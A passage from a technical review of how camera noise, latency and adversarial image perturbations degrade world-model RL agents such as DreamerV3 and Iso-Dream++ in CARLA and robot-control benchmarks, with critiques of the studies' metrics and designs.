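This error can also build up with little surprise when the camera freezes. In the next table, the filter again has $K = 0.9$. The car starts 20 m from the obstacle and moves 1 m closer each frame, and the filter knows the car's speed. The camera repeats its 20 m image for five frames and then recovers. The prior's standard deviation is fixed at 1 m and the posterior's at 0.3 m.

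| Frame | True gap | Gap in the image | Estimate | Error | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 19 m | 20 m | 19.9 m | 0.9 m | 1.2 |
| 3 (frozen) | 17 m | 20 m | 19.9 m | 2.9 m | 1.2 |
| 5 (frozen) | 15 m | 20 m | 19.9 m | 4.9 m | 1.2 |
| 6 (current) | 14 m | 14 m | 14.5 m | 0.5 m | 10.4 |

By the fifth frame the error is larger than the one caused by the single false reading, but the surprise has stayed at about a ninth of the 10.9 which that reading produced. The surprise jumps only when the camera starts working again. A model that also estimates the car's speed from the images might soon estimate a speed near zero, and the frozen frames would then fit its predictions even better.

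In CARLA, Zollicoffer and colleagues simulated latency by reusing old frames for several steps. As the lag became more severe, even agents that could switch off suspect sensors lost performance almost steadily on all three driving tasks. Their response to Gaussian noise and to random shifts in brightness or contrast was less regular. The researchers attribute the steady loss to disrupted temporal coherence. Weak surprise may also have contributed, but they did not test this.

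Delay causes a further problem when only some sensors are late. Wang and colleagues point out that each measurement may then be plausible on its own, even though the measurements together match no single state of the world. They cite two studies of agents that act on delayed or irregular observations, but neither isolates a failure of a world model with several sensors, so the effect of this mismatch is less well understood than its mechanism.

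### Early and frequent errors

The best measurements of how timing affects the harm come from robot-control tasks, not driving. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-style agents on 20 tasks, half with a simulated robot arm and half from the DeepMind Control Suite. It compared random pixel noise with worst-case perturbations, which are small changes to the image computed with full knowledge of the network to do as much harm as possible.

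They describe how an error travels with a linear approximation. Applied to the action, it is

$$\Delta a_t \approx \sum_{k \le t} J_H \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t} A_j\Big) B_k J_E\, \delta_k$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the change to frame $k$, $J_E$ is the response of the encoder to that change, and $B_k$ is the response of the latent state to the encoder's output. Each $A_j$ is the share of an error in the state that remains after one step, and $J_H$ is the response of the action to the state. In the one-number filter, $B$ is 0.9 and $A$ is 0.1, so an error in one frame shifts the state by 0.9 of its size immediately, 0.09 a frame later and 0.009 the frame after that. In a network whose $A_j$ are close to 1, the error would persist for many frames, and values above 1 would amplify it. The formula holds only for small changes, so it doesn't apply to a white frame. It also omits the effect of a wrong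 action on the next camera frames.

The timing tests used four Control Suite tasks. The table shows the plain Dreamer agent's scores, averaged over several perturbation strengths, with 1 being a perfect score. The worst-case perturbations are designed to increase the disagreement between prior and posterior.

| Perturbed frames | Random noise | Worst-case perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.911 | 0.585 |
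| First half of the episode | 0.917 | 0.748 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.942 | 0.802 |
| Every second frame | 0.921 | 0.803 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.966 | 0.950 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.966 | 0.963 |

Perturbing the first half did more harm than perturbing the second, and this type of worst-case perturbation had the same effect on the other three agents. How often frames were perturbed mattered even more than which half they were in. Perturbing a quarter of the frames left the score only about an eighth as far below perfect as perturbing all of them. This is consistent with the filter's quick recovery at each clean frame. Zhang, Tan and colleagues likewise conclude that clean frames can partly correct the state if they arrive often enough.

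On the ten Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer, a variant without a decoder, scored 0.819 under random noise. It scored 0.351 under perturbations that aimed to change its policy's output, 0.391 under those that aimed to displace its latent state, and 0.421 under those that aimed to make its prior and posterior disagree. Disturbing the latent state or its dynamics was therefore almost as damaging as disturbing the policy directly. However, these two kinds of latent perturbation were the most harmful in only 8 of the 80 combinations of agent and task.

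Perturbations designed to lower the critic's estimate were the most harmful in 32 combinations. A Dreamer agent does not use its critic while acting, so these perturbations must have caused harm by changing the latent state, which the actor also takes as input.

The worst-case figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary faults such as dirt and glare would cause such harm, because those faults are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points. The random noise in these tests does not represent them either, since it changed each pixel only slightly, while glare can erase the whole image.

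### How much harm stays in the memory

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the extra harm from early perturbations to errors that persist in the recurrent state. The harm could also come from falls, since a simulated walker that falls in the first half of an episode must get up again in the second, even if its latent state recovered at the first clean frame. The second half contains hundreds of clean frames, and two were enough in the filter to remove nearly all of the error.

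Wang and colleagues also ask how much of the performance lost in these experiments passes through the corrupted state, and how much through other parts of the agent that use the perturbed image. They argue that the name of a perturbation's target does not answer this, because it describes what the perturbation was designed to change rather than how the task came to fail. In a plain Dreamer agent, the actor has access to the image only through the latent state, so all the harm passes through that state at least once. It is still unknown how much of the harm comes from the false code at that moment, how much from the memory afterwards, and how much from the changed physical situation.

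One experiment tried to separate the effect of a corrupted current image from that of corrupted planning. It used LaDi-WM, a robot-manipulation system that plans with a world model. Restoring only the final observation, from which the system generates its action, recovered much of the performance even though the scoring of its plans was still under attack. This suggests that corruption of the current image can matter more than corruption of planning. But LaDi-WM also uses the final observation to refine its imagined futures, so the experiment does not isolate either effect.

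A driving simulator could provide a cleaner test because it can supply clean and corrupted versions of every frame. In one run, the actor would receive the code for the corrupted frame while the memory update used the code for the clean one. A second run would swap the two. Neither *ARB4WM* nor *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* reports this comparison. If it showed that most of the harm is immediate, the agent would mainly need a better code for the corrupted frame. If it showed that most of the harm persists in the memory, the agent would also need a way to keep corrupted frames out of the memory or to restore it afterwards.

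## How far performance falls under each type and level of noise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* provides the most direct evidence of how sensor noise affects a world-model agent in a driving simulator. Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted the inputs of trained DreamerV3 agents during test drives and measured how much reward the agents still earned.

### The tests

In CARLA, the agents performed three driving tasks: Stop Sign, Right Turn and Four Lane Driving. Between zero and five of the seven inputs listed earlier failed. Three tasks, four types of noise and six possible numbers of failed inputs give 72 settings. No sensor fails in 12 of these, so 60 settings involve noise.

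Each data point covers 15,000 steps, collected from several independent copies of the simulator. At ten frames per second, that would be 25 minutes of driving. The tests run in closed loop, so the agent's actions determine what it observes next.

A second group of CARLA tests gives the agent a single input and varies the noise's intensity (how strongly it changes a frame) and proportion (the share of frames it affects). These tests cover 192 settings on the Four Lane task alone.

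In the three Safety Gymnasium tasks (PointGoal1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1), the researchers corrupted each of the robot's views separately: from above, from the front and from a dashboard camera.

They used six types of noise, though not all of them in every group of tests:

| Noise | Effect on the image | Fault it imitates | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Changes each pixel by a random amount | Low light | All three groups |
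| Glare | Whitens the whole frame | Extreme overexposure | All three groups |
| Jitter | Shifts brightness or contrast at random | Unstable sensor | All three groups |
| Occlusion | Masks random regions | Partly blocked camera | CARLA with one input, Safety Gymnasium |
| Chromatic aberration | Shifts the colour channels slightly apart, which leaves coloured fringes | Lens that bends colours differently | CARLA with one input |
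| Latency | Repeats old frames for several steps | Delayed or frozen feed | CARLA with several inputs |

In these tests, "jitter" refers only to brightness and contrast, though engineers often use the word for shaking or irregular timing. The "glare" is also harsher than on most roads, where low sun usually hides only part of the view.

The noise types have no common scale of severity. A given intensity of Gaussian noise may remove much less information than the same intensity of glare. The tests can therefore show how an agent's performance changes as one type of noise gets worse, but they are a poor basis for ranking the types.

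### What happens to the unprotected agent

The unprotected agent is an ordinary DreamerV3 that trains on clean data and has no way to respond to a fault. In the CARLA tests with several inputs, its performance declined more steeply on every task and under every noise type than that of the other three methods, which all prepare the agent for noise or missing inputs. Its score often fell to near zero or below as more sensors failed.

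Zollicoffer and colleagues also report that glare and jitter severely misled the agents that could not identify and switch off failed inputs. Under latency, all four methods lost some performance, and the unprotected agent failed abruptly.

Their results for increasing noise are harder to apply to an ordinary agent. In the tests with several inputs, these results cover only two versions of their own method, both of which switch off suspect sensors. The near-steady decline under latency and the uneven response to Gaussian noise and jitter, described in the previous section, come from these versions. They could handle mild Gaussian noise or jitter by dropping the affected views, but their scores fell sharply at higher levels, especially at level 4 on the Four Lane task. An unprotected agent can't drop a view, so its scores may not follow the same pattern.

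The single-input tests do include the unprotected agent at different noise intensities, and its scores on the Four Lane task fell further below zero as the noise increased. For every method in these tests, corrupting a larger share of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly. This agrees with the robot-control results in the previous section, where clean frames helped the state recover if they came often enough.

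The comparison between proportion and intensity depends on the ranges the researchers chose. Once glare has turned a frame almost white, stronger glare removes little more information, while raising the proportion of frames with glare still destroys clean ones. A test that started from very faint glare might find a larger effect of intensity.

It is difficult to say how many points the unprotected agent loses in each setting because nearly all the driving results are available only as plots, both in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* and on its project page. Most of the CARLA scores printed as numbers are for protected agents on the Four Lane task, and these scores can vary widely. One protected agent averaged 242 with a spread of ±288 when Gaussian noise affected 75% of frames, so small gaps between the plotted curves may mean little.

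The only printed result for agents without protection comes from an unfamiliar scene, such as an accident or a blocked road, rather than a faulty sensor. An agent that made no special response scored 72 and failed every time. Another, instructed to carry out a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over, scored 266 on average but still failed in 63% of cases. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute these failures to the unfamiliar observations disturbing the latent state during the manoeuvre.

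The only printed figures that compare noise types for an unprotected model come from outside driving. Researchers gave Cosmos Predict 2.5, a world model that generates video, a recording of a robot arm pouring a drink, with noise in 75% of the input. The quality of its output was 0.787 under occlusion, 0.774 under chromatic aberration, 0.767 under Gaussian noise, 0.726 under glare and 0.719 under jitter. These scores rank the noise types, but the size of each loss can't be calculated without a score for the clean recording. As in the CARLA tests, glare and jitter were among the most harmful types.

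### Noise on a drawing

Four of the CARLA inputs are bird's-eye views that the simulator draws from its own data, and the most complete one combines all the available information. The other three inputs are not drawings, so every test with four or more failed sensors must corrupt at least one drawing.

A white or grainy map does not reproduce a camera fault, because the map is drawn and has no lens that could be affected by sun glare or mud. In a real car, software would have to produce such a map from sensor data, and it would fail in other ways. It might omit a pedestrian or place a car in the wrong lane, and the faulty map would still look clean. Latency is the exception, because a computed map can arrive late.

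This could make the tests either too easy or too hard. Five failures still leave two inputs intact, and if one of those is the complete drawing, the agent still has nearly all the information it had before. But an agent that learned to rely on the drawings may perform much worse when they turn white, which would not happen on a road. The number of failed sensors is also only a rough measure of severity, since an agent can probably do without the collision detector more easily than the complete drawing.

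Safety Gymnasium has a similar weakness. Its view from above shows the entire map, including hazards that obstacles hide from the robot's own cameras. While that view works, the robot may not need the other two views.

Real faults also tend to affect several sensors together. Heavy rain or low sun, for example, could degrade every forward-facing camera on a car at once. Zollicoffer and colleagues do not assume redundant sensors because the duplicates would suffer the same failures, yet their tests with several inputs always leave at least one clean. The tests are better evidence of how DreamerV3 responds when part of its input becomes unfamiliar than of how often a car would crash in bad weather.

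### Dividing the score by the cost

For Safety Gymnasium, Zollicoffer and colleagues plot each agent's average score and the ratio of score to cost. They use this ratio to show how safely the agent earns its reward, but it can favour a worse driver.

Suppose noise makes one robot overly cautious, so that it earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 3, while another earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 20. Their reward-to-cost ratios are 0.67 and 0.5, so the cautious robot ranks higher. But both robots are safe enough under the cost limit of 25 that Ji and colleagues used, and the second earns five times as much reward.

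The ratio can also fail to reveal unsafe driving. A robot that scores 20 at a cost of 30 exceeds the limit but has the same ratio as the timid one. A cost close to zero inflates the ratio, so a score of 1 at a cost of 0.1 beats a score of 30 at a cost of 5. If the score is negative, a higher cost improves the ratio. For example, a score of −10 gives a ratio of −2 at a cost of 5 and −0.5 at a cost of 20.

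These problems matter more under noise, because a robot that stops when its camera fails will earn little reward and may incur little cost. Separate figures for score and cost, with the limit marked, would be easier to interpret. Readers can estimate the cost by dividing the plotted score by the plotted ratio, if the researchers calculated the ratio from averages.

### Are world-model agents more fragile than model-free ones?

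The few direct comparisons of world-model and model-free agents under noise come from small simulated robots, and they do not suggest that world-model agents are more fragile. The CARLA tests do not show whether this holds for driving, because they include no standard model-free driver, such as one trained with PPO. Noise might harm world-model agents more because an error in the latent state can outlast the fault that caused it, but memory can also help an agent through a period of bad data.

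Chakraborty (2025), in *DREAMer-VXS*, trained a ground vehicle to explore rooms and corridors with LiDAR. The agent, also called DREAMer-VXS, uses an RSSM and learns its policy from imagined futures, like the Dreamer agents. Chakraborty compared it with SAC and TD3, a model-free method that uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid overrating actions. All three agents received the same LiDAR scans. The table shows how much performance each lost under three disturbances.

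| Disturbance | DREAMer-VXS | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the LiDAR distances (standard deviation 0.1 m) | 8% | 23% | 31% |
| 20% of LiDAR beams masked | 15% | 32% | 41% |
| Noise in the agent's actions | 12% | 28% | 35% |

At face value, the world-model agent is much more robust, but there are reasons for caution. The study is a single-author preprint that used a custom two-dimensional simulator without roads or traffic. Chakraborty reports the percentages without error bars and does not specify which performance measure they refer to. One measure is supposed to be a weighted percentage of the environment explored, yet it reaches 450 in one maze. The LiDAR noise is also mild, at 2% of the sensor's 5 m range.

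The comparison also fails to separate the effect of the world model from that of memory. Chakraborty describes SAC and TD3 as reactive, responding to the current scan, while DREAMer-VXS also has a recurrent memory. A model-free agent can have a memory too. Without added noise, removing the memory from DREAMer-VXS lowered its return from 315.8 to 245.8, below SAC's 290.1 and TD3's 275.4. The share of episodes that ended in a collision rose from 9% to 23%. Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from its memory, although Chakraborty reports no noise test for the version without one.

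In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) tested DreamerV3 and three model-free agents under camera blackouts: TD3, PPO and PPO-LSTM, which adds a recurrent memory to PPO. Each agent drove a simulated robot towards a goal in the centre of a 10 by 10 m maze. The camera image turned black whenever the robot entered a square zone at a random position. Each agent drove 100 episodes, and the researchers repeated this five times.

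The table gives the success rates of DreamerV3 and TD3, the two best agents. "Zone" means a blackout zone of 3 by 3 m.

| Agent | Trained without zones, tested without | Trained without zones, tested with | Trained with zones, tested without | Trained with zones, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
| TD3 | 88.8% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 73.2% |

Agents trained without blackouts succeeded about a fifth less often when a blackout zone covered 9% of the floor (19% less for DreamerV3 and 23% less for TD3). The gap between the two agents is too small to rank them, since DreamerV3's result with the zone has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points. All four agents succeeded far less often with zones of 5 by 5 m and 7 by 7 m.

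Wisniewski and colleagues then removed the obstacles and put the blackout zone around the goal. All four agents reached the goal in nearly every episode with a working camera, but almost always failed with a blackout zone of any size. PPO's successes fell from 100 out of 100 episodes to 5 because the robot stopped moving when the image turned black.

DreamerV3 and PPO-LSTM both have memory, and the goal was in the centre throughout their training, so in principle they could have remembered where it was and kept going. Their failure suggests that memory helps little in a blackout unless training encourages the agent to use it that way.

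After training with 3 by 3 m zones, DreamerV3 reached the goal on the empty map in 87 of 100 episodes with a zone of the same size, compared with 74 for TD3, 71 for PPO and 66 for PPO-LSTM. This is the study's clearest sign that a world model can help. Memory alone does not explain DreamerV3's lead, because PPO-LSTM also has memory and came last. But PPO-LSTM was difficult to train, and the researchers found no learning rate at which it could learn the LiDAR version of the task. A better model-free agent with memory might have come closer to DreamerV3.

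The LiDAR tests did not include DreamerV3, but two model-free agents, TD3 and PPO, differed widely in them. Wisniewski and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 m to the distances measured inside the zones. With a 7 by 7 m zone, TD3's success rate fell from 87.2% to 51.4% and PPO's from 83.0% to 35.2%. These are relative drops of 41% and 58%, a much wider gap than the one between DreamerV3 and TD3 in the small blackout zone. The choice of learning algorithm may matter more than whether the agent has a world model.

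One set of 100 PPO runs also shows why a single figure can be misleading. The noise reduced successes from 79 to 26, while crashes rose only from 21 to 24. In the other 50 runs, the robot ran out of time. Under the same conditions, a PPO agent trained with some noise reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times. Dividing successes by crashes gives 1.08 for the first agent and 0.96 for the second, so the first scores slightly higher even though it often stands still. Whether it should score higher depends on how bad a crash is compared with a failure to arrive, which the ratio doesn't take into account.

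Model-free agents can also be fragile in more realistic traffic. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replayed traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator, with other vehicles that react to the agent's car. They added Gaussian noise to the agents' 120 LiDAR-like distance readings, which had a range of 50 m, and ran 500 scenarios at each noise level.

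One agent used Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a model-free method that improves the policy while limiting the expected cost. In this test, a collision or leaving the road adds 2 to the cost. The agent's average cost rose from about 2 without noise to over 10, even at relatively low noise levels.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also gave CPO a small network that predicts how soon the next safety violation will occur, up to 60 steps ahead. The policy receives this prediction along with the sensor data. With the predictor, the cost stayed below 3 at every noise level they tested, and the car's commands varied less. The predictor reduced the variance of the commands by 79.7 percentage points when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% of the sensor range (5 m), but by only 3.5 points at 1%.

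The predictor is much simpler than a world model, but the result suggests that learning to predict danger can make an agent less sensitive to noise. Some of the benefit may come from more cautious driving. Without noise, adding the predictor reduced the share of scenarios in which CPO reached its destination from 88% to 82%, and its average route completion from 74% to 60%. The experiment used only Gaussian noise and included no world-model agent, so it cannot show which kind of agent is more robust.

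Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphWorld*, found that simulated snow, rain and fog roughly doubled the average collision rate of their world-model planner, from 0.08% to between 0.16% and 0.17%. The planner does not use reinforcement learning, and they tested it on recorded driving data, where a plan cannot change what the cameras capture next.

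## Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

One remedy for distractors is to store them apart from the things the agent needs, and several methods draw the line by control. When the agent turns the steering wheel, the car's heading changes, but the clouds drift on as before. A model that splits its latent state this way has two rules for the next step:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad z_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t)$$

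The part $s_t$ responds to the action $a_t$, and $z_t$ evolves without it. (In the DreamerV3 equations, $s_t$ was the true state of the world and $z_t$ the code. In this section they are the controlled and uncontrolled parts of the latent state.)

Pan, Zhu and colleagues built a model that separates what the agent controls from what it does not, based on an earlier Dreamer agent, and tested it in CARLA (*Iso-Dream*, 2022). They extended it to Iso-Dream++ in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023).

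### One frame in Iso-Dream++

A shared encoder processes the camera frame, and three branches handle its content separately. The controlled branch is an RSSM whose memory receives the last action as input. The uncontrolled branch is a second RSSM with its own memory, prior and posterior, and it normally runs without the action. The static branch has no dynamics; it encodes the first few frames of a sequence and supplies the content that stays the same.

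Each branch draws a full image, $\hat{o}^s_t$, $\hat{o}^z_t$ or $\hat{o}^b$. The first two also produce masks, $M^s_t$ and $M^z_t$, which determine how much each image counts at each pixel:

$$\hat{o}_t = \hat{o}^s_t\, M^s_t + \hat{o}^z_t\, M^z_t + \hat{o}^b\, (1 - M^s_t - M^z_t)$$

For example, the masks at a pixel on another car might be 0.2 and 0.7, which leaves 0.1 for the static image. If the three images have brightness 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 there, the combined brightness is 0.10 + 0.63 + 0.04 = 0.77.

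The reconstruction loss only compares the combined image with the real frame, so it does not matter to this loss which branch drew what. Iso-Dream therefore adds inverse dynamics, a small network that has to recover the last action from the controlled part before and after it:

$$\tilde{a}_{t-1} = \mathrm{MLP}(s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The training loss includes the squared error of this guess of the agent's action. If the lane markings have shifted to the right in the image, the agent probably steered left, so the controlled part has to contain something like the lane markings for the guess to be accurate.

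### When one branch learns everything

Inverse dynamics ensures that the controlled branch contains the effects of the agent's actions, but it doesn't penalise anything else stored there. The controlled branch can therefore also model uncontrolled motion, such as that of clouds, and the uncontrolled branch then learns almost nothing. Pan and colleagues saw this problem, which they call training collapse, in some training runs of the original Iso-Dream. They suggest that it may occur when the uncontrolled motion is easy to predict.

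The 2022 version already had one safeguard: it generates the controlled image from the prior, which does not use the current frame, and the uncontrolled image from the posterior, which does. The controlled branch can therefore generate only what it could predict. This may not have been enough because steadily drifting clouds are also predictable.

Iso-Dream++ adds a min-max variance constraint. During training, it feeds each branch several hypothetical actions from the same starting state and measures how much the $n$ predictions differ:

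$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}_t) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde{s}^{\,i}_t - \bar{s}_t)^2$$

Training raises this variance in the controlled branch, which receives the real action and its opposite, and lowers it in the uncontrolled branch, which receives those two actions and zero. After this stage, the uncontrolled branch always receives zero as its action.

Suppose the lane marking would be 1.2 m away after steering left and 1.8 m away after steering right. The mean is 1.5 m and the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A cloud would be in the same place either way, so its variance is zero. Storing the lane marking in the uncontrolled branch is therefore penalized, while storing the cloud in the controlled branch is neither penalized nor rewarded. This makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out.

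The constraint was tested on the DeepMind Control Suite with video backgrounds, not in driving. Over ten training runs per task, it raised scores on most tasks. The clearest gain was in Finger Spin, where a robotic finger has to keep an object turning and collapse had been common. Iso-Dream++ scored 938 there, compared with 816 without the constraint. In Cheetah Run, however, the simpler 2022 agent scored 659 and Iso-Dream++ scored 639.

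### Looking ahead at the traffic

The split also lets the model predict the uncontrolled part several steps ahead before the agent has chosen any actions, because that part does not depend on what the agent does next. The same prediction can be used for every possible action, whereas the planning variant of SafeDreamer has to simulate hundreds of action sequences.

Iso-Dream++ predicts the uncontrolled part over a window of $\tau$ steps and combines the result with the current controlled part:

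$$e_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(s_t\, z_{t:t+\tau}^{\top}\big)\, z_{t:t+\tau} + s_t$$

The product $s_t z^{\top}$ gives one score per future step, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With three future steps and scores of 0, 0 and 2, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. The actor then chooses its action from $e_t$. Unlike a plain DreamerV3 agent, Iso-Dream++ therefore predicts future steps while driving.

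Other drivers do react to the agent, though. If it moves into their lane, they usually brake. Iso-Dream++ allows for this with a dependency gate, a small network that reads both parts of the state and is either open ($w_t = 1$) or closed ($w_t = 0$):

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid z_t,\, w_t \odot s_t)$$

The gate affects only the first predicted step, because the later controlled states do not exist yet. In heavy traffic, the agent tended to stay behind the car in front until the gate was added, after which it overtook more readily because it had learned that other drivers would slow down. This expectation is reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic, since real drivers may not slow down.

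### Why control is the wrong line for a road

A driver needs everything in the middle column of this table, but a split by control separates the rows.

| | Matters for driving | Does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls it | Position in the lane | The car's own shadow |
| Agent does not control it | The car ahead | Clouds |

Whether Iso-Dream++ uses the uncontrolled part depends on prior knowledge of the task. For the control tasks with video backgrounds, Pan and colleagues knew that this part was useless, so they excluded it from the policy and the reward predictor. For driving, they kept it because they knew it contained the other cars.

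But on a road the uncontrolled part contains both cars and clouds, and the switch keeps or discards them together. The attention weights don't separate them either, since each weight applies to a whole future moment, so the actor has to learn by itself which contents of that moment to ignore. Needing such knowledge also makes the method harder to reuse. In the 2022 study, Pan and colleagues tried one architecture on all their benchmarks and found that each benchmark had its own requirements.

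The moving camera makes the separation even harder, because turning the car changes the whole image, including the roadside trees. In CARLA, Iso-Dream++ represented mountains and trees mainly in the controlled branch, although they are irrelevant to driving, and other vehicles mainly in the uncontrolled branch, with some overlap. The Reafferent background described earlier would be harder still to separate, since it changes with the agent's last action.

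### Adding the reward

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, divided the state by relevance to the reward instead. They first tested whether a larger model helps by training the original Dreamer on Cheetah Run at half, normal and double size. Size made little difference when the background was plain. All three models scored much lower with a complex background, but the larger ones did better. These results are more direct evidence than the earlier language-model results that distractors use up capacity, although they cover only one task and an old agent.

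Task Informed Abstractions (TIA) trains two RSSMs, both of which receive the agent's actions. The task model must predict the reward from its features $s^+_t$, while the reward should be impossible to predict from the distractor model's features $s^-_t$. The two models reconstruct the frame together, using a mask much as Iso-Dream does. The policy learns only from futures imagined by the task model.

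To keep reward information out of the distractor model, TIA uses an adversarial objective:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{Radv}} = -\lambda \max_q \ln q(r_t \mid s^-_t)$$

Training alternates between two steps. A predictor $q$ first learns to estimate the reward from the distractor model's features $s^-_t$, and the distractor model then changes those features so that the predictor fails. An empty distractor model would also satisfy this objective, leaving the task model to reconstruct the whole frame. Fu and colleagues prevent this with an extra loss that trains the distractor model to reconstruct the frame on its own as well.

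Training a model on inverse dynamics, which means predicting an action from the observations before and after it, is not enough to find what matters. If a robot arm pushes an object, the model can infer the action from the arm's movement alone, so its features need not include the object. Likewise, a driving model can infer steering from the lane markings and leave out the car ahead.

TIA did better than Dreamer on many of the visual control tasks tested, some of which showed videos of car driving behind a simulated body. The experiments did not include a driving simulator. TIA could be weaker there because traffic may affect the reward only occasionally. As long as the car ahead causes neither braking nor a crash, the distractor model could represent it and still be unable to predict the reward.

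Denoised MDPs, a 2022 method, uses both distinctions at once. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the method sorts information into the four cells of the table above and trains the policy only on what is both controllable and relevant to reward. Taken literally, that would exclude the car ahead, because the agent does not control it. *HarmonyDream* (2023) also points out that Denoised MDPs leaves the weight of the reward loss unchanged, so the image loss can still dominate and the reward may be too weak a signal to guide the sorting.

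Two recent papers continue this work outside driving. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Dreamer 4-type world model and re-encodes its latent state into the same four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two relevant groups predict the reward. It scored 14% higher than the original world model, but on clean tasks, so the gain does not measure resistance to distractors. *CF-JEPA* separates what the agent controls from what it does not without using any reward data. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges that this works for background pixels but cannot capture things that interfere with the task, such as an object blocking the view. Other cars interfere with driving in much the same way.

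### Results on a simulated highway

The CARLA results for Iso-Dream and Iso-Dream++ date from 2022 and 2023, so they are history rather than a ranking of current agents. The task was highway driving in Town04, one of CARLA's maps. The agent had to get as far as possible in 1,000 steps without hitting a barrier or any of 30 moving vehicles. Its only camera was on the roof, with a 60-degree view and frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The reward per step was

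$$r_t = v^{\top}\hat{u}\,\Delta t - 10^{-4} \cdot \text{impact} - |\text{steer}|$$

where $v^{\top}\hat{u}$ is the speed along the highway, $\Delta t$ is 0.05 seconds, and steering ranges from −1 to 1.

After 500,000 training steps, Iso-Dream++ earned a reward of about 60 per episode, compared with 25 for Denoised MDPs and 10 for DreamerV2. It also beat DreamerV3 and DreamerPro, which does not reconstruct images, but Pan and colleagues show those two scores only in a plot. They used three training runs per agent in the 2022 comparison and do not state the number for the main 2023 comparison.

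A score of 60 is not high, although the lead looks large. The first term of the reward is distance in metres, so a car that never steered or crashed would earn 60 by driving 60 m. Steering at a tenth of the maximum throughout would subtract 100 points over 1,000 steps, so a car that did this without crashing would have to drive 160 m to score 60. At a steady 20 m/s, a car would cover 1,000 m in a full 50-second episode. The return doesn't show how often the agent crashed.

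The baseline results may also be unreliable. In the same study, DreamerV3 scored 124 on Finger Spin with video backgrounds, far below the 755 of its predecessor, DreamerV2. If DreamerV3 was poorly set up for that task, it may have been poorly set up in CARLA too.

The ablations are more informative because they compare versions of the same agent. Removing inverse dynamics or the prediction of future traffic lowered the score, as did replacing the attention weights with a plain list of future states. Removing the static branch lowered it by about 15%. The original Iso-Dream, which lacks the variance constraint and the dependency gate, also did worse than Iso-Dream++. Pan and colleagues attribute much of that gap to the gate, because collapse was less of a problem in CARLA than in the control tasks.

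A window of 5 steps gave the best result, with little difference at 10 or 15, while a window of zero was much worse. At 0.05 seconds per step, 5 steps cover only a quarter of a second, so it is surprising that the preview helped so much. With a window of zero, the attention formula contains no uncontrolled states, so that version may have lacked information about present traffic as well as future traffic. The 2022 ablation avoids this problem because the policy still received the current uncontrolled state. It also did worse than the full agent, but it lacked the attention mechanism too.

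Another experiment supports the split itself. Other cars move the same way by day and night, so Pan and colleagues trained the uncontrolled branch in daylight and reused it at night. This helped Iso-Dream++ considerably, but pretraining DreamerV2 the same way helped only a little.

These driving tests included traffic, scenery and changes in lighting, but no sensor faults. The study's only noise test used the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents trained with simple video backgrounds and were then tested with either Gaussian noise or harder videos. The table averages the scores over four tasks.

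| Agent | Simple videos | Simple videos with Gaussian noise | Harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iso-Dream++ | 847 | 786 | 605 |
| DreamerPro | 532 | 493 | 396 |
| Denoised MDPs | 297 | 283 | 86 |

Iso-Dream++ scored highest in every column, but both it and DreamerPro lost about 7% under Gaussian noise. On the harder videos, Iso-Dream++ lost 29% and DreamerPro 25%. The split seems to have helped the agent learn the task among distractors more than it helped with new disturbances. Since the strength of the noise is not stated, the 7% losses may only mean that it was mild.

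### A world on rails

In *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) used a stricter split in CARLA. They assumed that nothing outside the agent's car reacts to it. Their model therefore predicts only the car's own motion, using simple vehicle physics with a few learned parameters, and replays recorded traffic for everything else.

On straight routes, an agent with this split model succeeded in 44% of drives in the training town and 52% in an unseen town, compared with 37% and 44% for an ordinary Dreamer agent. With 25 routes per town, that is a gain of about two routes in each. Both agents failed on every route with a turn and throughout NoCrash, a harder benchmark, even when its roads were empty.

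Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few turns. The split did not cause the failure, because their own method used the same model of the car and succeeded on all the straight and turning routes. Their method calculated the value of each action from a table and trained a camera-based policy on the results, whereas Dreamer learned from imagined futures.

The experiment provides little evidence about distractors. Both Dreamer agents learned offline from driving logs that listed the positions of cars and lanes, and they also used the logs during the tests, so they never had to find a car among clouds in an image. It does show that an assumption known to be false can still be useful. The full method assumed that other drivers do not respond to the agent, yet it ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time.

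### Action signals without a world model

Two model-free methods use actions to train only the image encoder. Both build on SAC and were tested in CARLA with a 300-degree view and changing weather.

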